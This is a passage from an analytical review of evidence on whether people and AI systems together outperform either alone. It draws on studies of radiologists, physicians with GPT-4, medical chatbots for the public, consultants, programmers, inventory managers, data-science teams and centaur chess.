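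The teams did better than either member alone on all three tasks, so synergy is possible when the two are evenly matched. Teams shown explanations did not do significantly better than teams shown the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. In the worked example, this would be like gaining some of the 17% of questions that only the AI gets right and losing about as many of the 12% that only the person gets right.

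Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by explaining only the AI's top answer when the AI was confident, and its top two answers when it was not. This did not significantly improve the teams' performance either. An explanation that is equally persuasive for right and wrong answers changes how much people rely on the AI, but does not help them judge when to rely on it.

### The radiology experiment

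Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether AI predictions and contextual information about the patient each improve professional radiologists' performance. Only the contextual information did so on average.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes data that appear to come from this experiment. 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays. In one of three designs, 159 of them each read 60 X-rays: 15 with only the AI's predictions, 15 with only the patient's clinical history, 15 with both, and 15 with neither. They gave probabilities instead of yes or no answers, so researchers can measure how far the AI moved their opinions.

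Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion, looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also estimates 80%. If the two estimates were independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI has added almost nothing and the radiologist should stay near 80%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap becomes too confident when the AI agrees, and one who also gives the AI too little weight adjusts their estimate too little when it disagrees.

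Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This is an argument for deferral. The study deserves more weight than most experiments with crowdworkers because it tested professionals and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Both mistakes still appear in the August 2026 version of the paper. But the study covers only one profession and one kind of AI, and people may learn to use a tool better over months of practice.

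Reliance on AI changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

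The change may mean that the radiologists learned to trust a good tool, or that they stopped checking it. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether the radiologists chose correctly.

Language models could make people's reliance on AI better or worse. Users can question a chatbot's explanations, but a chatbot can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Written arguments did not significantly help on the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment either, which hints that a chatbot's explanations may not help. A language model's confidence may also be a poorer guide to whether its answer is right. Guo and colleagues warn that language models trained on human feedback can be so overconfident that they rarely express low confidence, which would undermine any rule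 that depends on their doing so.

Teams using generative AI still do worse on average than their better member. That average does not show how much of the shortfall comes from overlapping errors and how much from bad choices.

### Is synergy the right yardstick?

If an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can improve just by always following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, one would then involve a person. Critics of synergy can reply that those reasons are often why a person is involved. A hospital may want a doctor to make the final decision because someone must answer for it, or because a doctor might notice that the AI was never meant for this kind of patient.

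Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise further objections to judging teams by synergy. Researchers can measure synergy only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to trust on a current case. A team can improve on average while doing worse for one group of patients. Two poor decision-makers can achieve synergy and still perform poorly as a team. Synergy also ignores the resources a team uses, so a tiny gain that doubles the time per case counts as a success.

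Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless want to keep synergy in a smaller role, as evidence that a way of working is reliable. That matters to a patient or regulator deciding whether to accept its results. Reliability doesn't require synergy, though. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a person who always accepted its answers would be perfectly reliable. A record of synergy isn't enough to make a process reliable either, because the process also needs things like testing under realistic conditions, monitoring after updates and clear responsibility for errors.

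This is a sensible compromise, and some of the objections are about how performance is scored. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, researchers can give each miss 20 times the weight and test whether the team beats its better member on that measure. Ferrario and colleagues accept that the definition extends to other payoffs in this way.

Accountability is harder to score, but comparing the team with the AI alone still shows how much accuracy the team gives up for it. In the worked example, a person who chooses at random when they disagree with the AI lowers accuracy from 85% to 82.5%, which adds 25 errors per 1,000 cases. A hospital might reasonably accept that to have a doctor responsible for each decision. But a doctor who cannot tell when the AI is wrong is not a reliable safety measure, even if they take the blame for its errors.

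## What happens when professionals work with AI?

AI often helps professionals work faster or better, although in some careful trials it made no clear difference. Fewer studies also tested the AI alone. In those from medicine, the AI alone did about as well as physicians using it, or much better. Two studies from 2026, one in inventory management and one in data science, report synergy, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. The evidence from the inventory study is much stronger.

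Most of the well-known experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their AI scores are out of date. But the way people ask for and use advice has probably changed less than the models.

### Physicians

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their normal references, such as medical databases and Google, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

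For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these parts without knowing where each answer came from. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, its median score was 92%.

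The comparison with the model alone is the weakest part of the trial. The model's 92% comes from three runs on six cases, and its lead over physicians working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in using the model, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because answers earned nothing for findings they left out, and the model could write at length while physicians had ten minutes per case. Clinicians had also already examined the patients and written up the facts. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as a case for diagnosis without physicians.

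Even so, the physicians gained little of the model's advantage despite having access to it. They may have asked it poor questions or ignored good replies, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

GPT-4 was more useful when physicians had to decide what to do for a patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 practising physicians worked through five cases between November 2023 and April 2024. They received the information in stages and had to choose tests and treatments and weigh the risks. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found augmentation but no synergy.

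### Where information gets lost

Members of the public also ask models for medical advice, usually without a physician to check it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recorded such conversations and identified where they went wrong. Although the participants were not professionals, the study shows most clearly how a good answer can fail to reach the person who needs it.

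Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms described. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

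When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group, which used a search engine, did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models were less accurate at judging urgency. On their own, they chose the right response in only 56.3% of cases, while people chose it in about 43%, with or without a model. Even a person who followed the models' advice perfectly would have gone to the wrong place, or wrongly stayed at home, in nearly half of cases.

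The transcripts show two separate losses on the first question. One occurred before the model had suggested anything relevant:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, this stage accounted for a loss of about 26 percentage points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. In nine of those 16, the user never added more symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark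 room.

The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more, and happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were right, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This is the same problem as deciding which of two conflicting answers to trust, except that users had a list of conditions to choose from.

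The scoring probably exaggerates both losses somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. This rewards long lists, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were also acting out a scenario for £2.25, and someone with a real headache might describe it either more or less carefully. But the control group, which had the same scenarios and scoring, did better.

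Better medical knowledge would not fix either loss. Physicians ask questions because patients do not know which symptoms matter, and a model could ask them too. It could also commit to its best suggestion and explain what evidence would count against that suggestion. Developers would have to test such changes on people. When Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios real users would find hard.

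### Consultants and product developers

Office work is harder to score than a diagnosis. The main experiments compare people who have AI with people who do not, so they measure augmentation. Their main results don't show how well the AI would have done alone.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of them worked on 18 small tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe, all of which the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher in quality. Those who had done worst in an earlier test gained the most.

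Other consultants had to use a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, but the notes contained the detail needed to correct it. About 84% of consultants without AI gave the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

The researchers had picked the second task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants. Current models might well solve it. But the two tasks looked similarly difficult to the consultants, who had no sign that GPT-4 was reliable on one and unreliable on the other. GPT-4 wrote just as fluently on both. Newer models fail on different tasks, and users still have to find out which ones.

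In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues asked whether AI can replace a human colleague. In 2024, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had help from a GPT-4 model. The table gives the quality of each group's proposals, in standard deviations above the proposals of people who worked alone without AI.

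| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. This difference mostly disappeared among people who had AI, which suggests that the model provided some of the knowledge a colleague from the other group would have brought.

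Adding a second person to someone who already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02. The second person may still be useful, because pairs with AI produced more than their share of the very best proposals, and a company looking for one good product may care more about those than about the average. But if the model would have produced equally good proposals on its own, then neither person added much. The study could easily have settled this by including an AI-only group.

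Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent from the GPT-4 generation that could send messages and edit the shared work. The people with agents produced 60% more advertisements per worker. Because a human pair has two workers, this implies that a person and an agent together made about a fifth fewer advertisements than two people did.

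The human-AI teams wrote better text, while the human pairs chose better images. When Ju and Aral ran the advertisements online, where people saw them about 5 million times, both kinds of team did about equally well overall. This is an unusually good test of quality because it measures what readers did, not what graders thought. The result favours agents from an employer's perspective, since the human-AI teams needed half as many people to do about as well. It isn't evidence of synergy, because Ju and Aral didn't run any advertisements made by agents alone.

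### Programmers

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost any other profession, which has made its effect on them hard to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

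The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI instead increased it by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are therefore poor evidence, and many productivity surveys rely almost entirely on them.

The slowdown itself is weaker evidence about programming in general. These developers knew their projects well, so the AI could add little to their knowledge, and the projects had high standards that AI-written code often failed to meet without further work. Someone starting a new program or working in unfamiliar code might have benefited from the same tools.

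METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

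Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools have improved, but it is not fully reliable, since developers in the first trial felt faster with AI even though they were slower. Developers who run several agents while doing something else also cannot easily tell how long each task took. METR said it would change its methods for these reasons.

### Synergy in managing stock

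In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that people and a language model together managed stock more profitably than either did alone. In their game, a player sells one fashion product and decides how many units to order in each period. Every sale earns a profit and every unsold unit costs money to store. The score is the player's profit as a fraction of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

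Sixty-nine people played the game in a classroom. Demand was taken from the clothing company H&M's sales of a swimsuit, a blazer and a pair of trousers. The AI was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly small model from late 2025. A standard stock-control formula also recommended an order in each period. Each person played up to three rounds, one under each of the three arrangements that involve people.

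| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| The model, which sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| The model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees the advice and reasoning of the model | 0.534 |

If we take the better of the person's and the model's results on each product, the average is 0.484. The team's 0.534 is 10% higher, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

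People improved on the model by noticing things it missed. A quarter of the orders for trousers never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model sometimes accepted the formula's figure, and people then ordered more than the model advised. They also ordered fewer blazers than the model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could reason about lost orders and seasons too, and often did. People and the model had similar abilities, but teaming them up could help because they made some different mistakes.

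How people and the model shared the work mattered as much as who took part. People who could only give the model general guidance every four periods scored 0.464, slightly below the model alone. They may have spotted the same problems, but they could not correct individual orders.

The "person alone" in this comparison still saw the formula's advice. Many companies already manage stock this way, so it is a fair baseline for a manager wondering whether to add a language model. It is less clear how people would have done without the formula, since its advice was poor on these products and may have misled them.

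Another AI-only arrangement might also have done better. In a separate test without people, on 400 cases with real sales data and predictable delivery times, the model did slightly better when it forecast demand and the formula calculated the order (0.537) than when the model made the final decision (0.525). The researchers did not try this arrangement in the game, where two of the three products had predictable deliveries. A gain of that size would not erase the team's lead, but using a larger model than Gemini 3 Flash might.

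A team's average could also beat both the average person and the model without any real teamwork, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. No player would then have done better than both their own judgement and the model's. When Baek and colleagues compared teams with this stricter standard, the gain was clear for the swimsuit (0.048, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.091). The difference was slightly negative for the blazer and slightly positive for the trousers, and either result could be due to chance.

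They also estimated how many people beat the stricter standard. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so they compared whole groups. Suppose 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the model's, but only 20% score below it when working with the model. Working with the model must then have lifted at least 50% of people above that level. By this reasoning, at least 60% of players beat the standard on the swimsuit, 30% on the blazer and 36% on the trousers.

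The last two figures are less reliable than they look. The method searches for the level at which the gap between the groups is widest, and with only about 20 players in each group, a gap of 10 or 20 points can easily arise by chance. The experiment is good evidence that synergy occurred on average and that many individuals gained on one product. But it covered only three products and a class of volunteers with nothing at stake, so it doesn't show how often working stock managers would see the same benefit.

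### Synergy in data science

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its claim of synergy on a less even comparison. The researchers held a ten-day competition in October 2025, in which 29 teams with 80 members in total worked on up to 17 problems from six industries, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital or which insurance claims were fraudulent. Teams could use any AI tools. The researchers later ran AI systems on the same problems and worked out where each would have ranked.

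The best team scored 0.860 on a scale where 1 means first place on every problem. Three AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.510, 0.458 and 0.382, which would have put them between ninth and eleventh. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone.

No team had to work without AI, so the competition cannot show that AI improved anyone's result. The strongest teams beat these agents, but they had ten days and up to 100 attempts at each problem, while the agents had 10 minutes per problem, or less than three hours for all 17. Comparing one run of an agent with the best of 29 teams also favours the teams, since the winner of any contest is partly lucky.

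The problems also favoured people. Luo and colleagues generated the data artificially and hid useful information in images, documents and text, so that standard methods applied to the main table would do badly. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent understands an industry, but it means the size of the gap depends partly on how the problems were designed. One difference favoured the agents: Claude Opus 4.7 was newer than any model the teams could have used in October 2025.

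Most teams did worse than the agents. The median team scored 0.156, but teams received zero for any problem they skipped, so a low score often reflects missing entries more than poor ones. A company choosing between an agent and a typical group of analysts can't learn much from the winner's score or the median.

The teams' own accounts are more useful than the ranking. Some teams compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which were not in the data. Several tested elaborate methods suggested by an AI and found that these lowered their scores. Others chose a model with a slightly worse test result because they suspected that the better one had merely fitted quirks of the sample. A few started with fully autonomous agents but abandoned them because they were expensive and hard to control. These teams then chose the approach themselves and had the AI write the code. The accounts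 are self-reports from competitors explaining their own results, but they describe specific contributions that an experiment could test.

### What newer models have changed

The data-science problems give a rare comparison of models from different years on the same work. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.183 when asked once for a complete solution to each problem, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored 0.415. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.391 in the same test, and 0.458 as a coding agent that could run its program and revise it. Without human help, the newer models would have beaten most of the teams.

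In medicine, the AI's lead over unaided physicians also appears to have grown. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss a system from 2025 that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. They point out that the cases were exceptionally hard, that the physicians were generalists who could not search for information or ask a colleague, and that the company behind the system did the study. A fairer comparison would let physicians search for information and consult specialists. The result also doesn't show how physicians would perform with the system's help. With GPT-4, getting physicians to benefit from the AI proved harder than getting the AI to perform well alone.

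More capable models could reduce the losses that Bean and colleagues found, by asking better questions and giving more consistent answers. They could also increase those losses, because they have more knowledge that a poor conversation can fail to convey to the user. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether users will benefit.

People have kept their advantage over AI longest in extended tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite an older comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Agents have improved a lot since then, but in *MerchantBench*, a simulation in which eight recent models each ran an online shop for 365 days, the best model ended with only 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.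 The shop's decisions depend on each other over months and some results arrive late, so an early mistake can keep costing money long afterward. A person who checked such a model's decisions during the year would find many to correct.

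## What have chess and Go shown about playing with engines?

For some years after engines overtook the world's best chess players, a person with an engine could still outplay an engine alone. People helped by preparing openings and directing the engine's analysis. This help mattered less as engines improved, and its effect is no longer clear from tournament results. In Go, professionals have played better since superhuman programs appeared. An amateur has learned to beat one of those programs almost every time by exploiting a weakness that researchers have struggled to remove.

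### From León to the 2005 freestyle tournament

After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov proposed that people and machines play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described the aim as the highest level of chess ever played, combining "the best of man and machine". In June 1998 he played six games of advanced chess in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another top player. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5.

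The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without engines a month earlier. With engines, both players could check their ideas for tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's skill at avoiding them gave him less of an advantage. Ten games are too few to prove this, but the pattern was similar among the consultants who used GPT-4, where those with the lowest earlier scores gained the most.

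Freestyle chess went further and let a side include any number of people, engines and databases. In May and June 2005, the online server Playchess held a freestyle tournament with a first prize of $10,000. The entrants included teams of grandmasters and the chess supercomputer Hydra. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who played as "ZackS" and used three ordinary computers. Their chess ratings were about 1,700 and 1,400, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2,500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about three-quarters of the points in their games. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from another strong player and computers.

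Kasparov's explanation has become the lesson usually drawn from the story. In an essay excerpted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he wrote that a "weak human + machine + better process" beats a powerful computer on its own and, more remarkably, a strong player who works with the machine in a worse way.

The tournament supports the claim about computers on their own fairly well. Both Hydra machines were eliminated before the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), the only engine to reach the quarter-finals without human help then lost badly to a grandmaster using a weaker machine. But six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, so strong players did well too.

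The amateurs won only one game of the final and drew the other three, so it is also weak evidence that they were better than Dobrov's team. If two equal teams draw half their games, one of them will still win a four-game match nearly three-quarters of the time. Cramton and Stephen's earlier results are more impressive. They scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event, finishing a point ahead of everyone else both times.

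They did not repeat their success. ChessBase wrote in 2006 that they "couldn't keep it up" despite repeated attempts. Stephen did reach the final of the fourth tournament, but as an engine player. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) gives the full results of the June 2007 qualifying event, in which ZackS came 54th of 112. This doesn't prove that the 2005 win was luck, since freestyle results varied a great deal. The English player Anson Williams came 83rd in the same event and won the next tournament in the series a few months later.

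A bigger problem for Kasparov's conclusion is that nobody measured the teams' processes separately from their results. He inferred from the amateurs' win that they had the better process. To test his claim, someone would have to rate the teams' methods before they played, or have the same people try different methods. The 2005 tournament shows that two modest players with a good method could beat grandmasters with engines, but not how often that would happen or how much of the win was due to the method.

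### What centaurs did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they usually picked three candidates or fewer, from experience or because their engines agreed on them. They split the candidates and analysed them separately. When one found a promising continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They thought their main strengths were their opening preparation and their knowledge of how each engine evaluated different kinds of position.

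The decisive game of the final shows how much the preparation mattered. Dobrov had answered their usual opening well in the first game, so they switched to one that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games against engines. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game that Stephen had found months earlier. By then they had slightly more time on the clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds and they were playing from memory, while Dobrov was spending minutes on each move. Later they rejected the move that nearly all their engines ranked first, and continued with their plan while Fritz rated the position as slightly better for Dobrov.

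They also tried to get around the horizon effect. An engine examines possible continuations only to a certain depth, so it can miss a danger or an opportunity just beyond that depth. A person can play the most likely moves on the screen and have the engine search again from the new position.

Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, describes a game that the German player Erdogan Günes could have won by continuing his attack with a queen check. His engines rated the position as about even either way, so he exchanged pieces and drew. In later tests, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes on a four-core computer to show the check as its first choice, and Stockfish needed three minutes. But when someone entered the check and the obvious moves that followed, Stockfish found the key sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had three and a half minutes for the move, so he could have found the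 win by entering the right line into the engine, even if he had not understood the sacrifice himself.

Centaurs could also prepare for a particular opponent. An engine playing automatically tends to choose the same openings, so a centaur can look up the engine's earlier games and steer towards positions it handles badly. Alvin Alcala, a freestyle player from the Philippines, prepared this way for an engine that had already lost with the French Defence in the same tournament. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, he chose a reply to the French that he thought gave better winning chances against engines.

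Centaur chess was mostly unlike the usual experiment, in which an AI gives an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Centaurs did much of their work before the game, and during it they decided which questions the engine should analyse. When engines disagreed, centaurs had to choose between them, but they could investigate further first.

Human involvement slowed centaurs down and led to mistakes. Nickel points out that an engine playing alone loses no time to an operator and keeps calculating while its opponent thinks. Centaurs had to enter moves by hand, and they sometimes misread the analysis or ran short of time. Additional helpers could share the work, but coordinating them also took time.

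### Were the moves better?

Tournament results depend on hardware, pairings and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan analyzed the moves instead. His 2013 University at Buffalo study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used the newer engine Stockfish 4 to judge games from the eight freestyle tournaments that Playchess held between 2005 and 2008. He compared them with engine-versus-engine games from the same years.

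Stockfish analysed each position to a depth of 19, or about 19 single moves ahead, counting both sides. Regan then calculated how often the players had chosen Stockfish's top move and how much worse their moves were than that move on average, according to Stockfish's evaluations. He calculated this average both with and without adjusting for how far ahead one side was. He left out positions in which one side led by more than the value of three pawns. Each performance in his data covered at least 100 moves.

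There were 850 freestyle performances and almost exactly as many by engines alone, so freestyle teams should have taken about half the top places if the two groups had played equally well. When performances were ranked by agreement with Stockfish, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. When they were ranked by either measure of average error, freestyle teams took slightly less than half the top places.

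The error measures are probably the better guide to quality, because a player can often choose a different move from Stockfish's without losing anything. Agreement with Stockfish might also overstate how well centaurs play, because a team that compares several engines and picks the move they agree on will tend to pick the move that another engine ranks first.

However, the comparison on errors was unfair to the centaurs because the engine games that did best on those measures came from matches with longer thinking times. Freestyle teams would have done better in a comparison with engines from the other major computer events. Regan's data therefore suggest that centaurs played at least as well as engines given similar time, but don't establish a large advantage.

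*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared results in ordinary chess, centaur chess and tournaments between engines. Players' ability at ordinary chess did not predict their success with engines, and in some comparisons stronger players tended to do worse with engines. Success depended on skills specific to working with the machine, which differed from person to person.

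The tournament results fit this. About 20 titled players entered the 2007 qualifying event, but none of the grandmasters among them reached the final. Nickel later blamed the masters' poor freestyle results on their inexperience with computers, and thought that by 2014 they had learned a lot. If he is right, their chess knowledge may have had some value that their inexperience hid. Players also chose whether to enter, and a grandmaster with a busy career had less reason than an enthusiast to spend time testing openings against engines. The study shows that ordinary chess skill was not enough, but it cannot show that such skill was useless to someone who was also expert at using engines.

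### The shrinking advantage

Even in the early tournaments, centaurs did not always win. ChessBase described the second event, in 2006, as dominated by engines. The winning team ran Hydra, though a person probably coordinated and checked its analysis. In the qualifying event of June 2007, about half the participants let an engine play automatically, and five of the ten finalists were engines playing alone. An engine running on 32 processors came first.

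The same engine came only sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). One likely reason is that the finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare. Nickel says that throughout these years centaurs had a larger advantage in finals like this one, where everyone plays everyone, than in open events with pairings at short notice.

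By 2014 the advantage was small. The Freestyle Battle of that year had 30 participants, who could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Nickel gives the results of the 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 of its 29 rounds. Broken down by colour, they were:

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
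| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

White has a small advantage from moving first, and the centaurs had White more often. If they had played each colour equally often, with their scoring rate for each colour unchanged, they would have scored about 54%, a rating advantage of only about 30 points. Even the unadjusted result of 24 wins to 13 is not conclusive, because two equal sides would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

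Nickel concludes from the difference between results with White and with Black that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting White's opening advantage, and almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. Hardware also mattered. One privately developed engine, running on powerful machines, played 30 of the 96 games and scored exactly 50% against centaurs, so the centaurs' whole lead came from games against other engines, mostly Stockfish. A centaur team led by Anson Williams still won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But in a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur finished third.

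An experiment from July 2014 shows how little a strong player could do to help an engine against a much stronger one. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky describes playing with Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, against Stockfish 5. Stockfish was rated about 240 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 80% of the points against Rybka alone. Naroditsky hoped his judgement would make up some of the difference, but he lost the first two games.

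Naroditsky made mistakes both by following Rybka and by overruling it. In the first game he "blindly followed" its top suggestion and lost a pawn, then later rejected its advice when the advice was right. In the second he correctly rejected a suggestion and defended for more than 50 moves. Then, tired, he quickly played the move that Rybka briefly preferred, which ruined his position. Two games are weak evidence about grandmasters in general, and he had no special experience of centaur play. But his account shows how hard it is for an expert to judge when an engine is wrong about a position that the expert also finds difficult.

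Programs have since also taken over one of the person's jobs in centaur chess. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* that the person's main role was often to decide which engine to trust when engines disagreed. As the engines grew stronger, this stopped being worthwhile. Researchers at Google DeepMind then combined up to ten versions of their chess program AlphaZero, each trained to play in a different style, and had software choose among them. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, so diversity still helped even though no person supplied it or made the choice.

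Chess engines are now much stronger than people. In 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in fast online games, despite starting each game without one of its knights (McShane, 2025, *Man and machine*). If people still improve an engine's play, they probably don't do it by finding better moves during a game.

### Correspondence chess

People are most likely to add something to an engine's play when they have plenty of time. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and submit their moves online. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, partly because nobody could enforce a ban. Nickel was only a strong club player at ordinary chess, but in 2005 he played Hydra, then probably the strongest chess computer, by correspondence over many months and won two games and drew one.

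In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, who was then ranked ninth in the United States and had used the same computer since 2008, explains how he works with an engine. He plays out its suggested plans, assesses the resulting positions, then goes back and has it analyse his own ideas and moves that neither had examined. In his notes he sorts the possible moves by piece to avoid overlooking any. He says that the best move is not always the one the engine rates highest, and that a player who simply copies a powerful engine can get a decent rating but won't reach the top.

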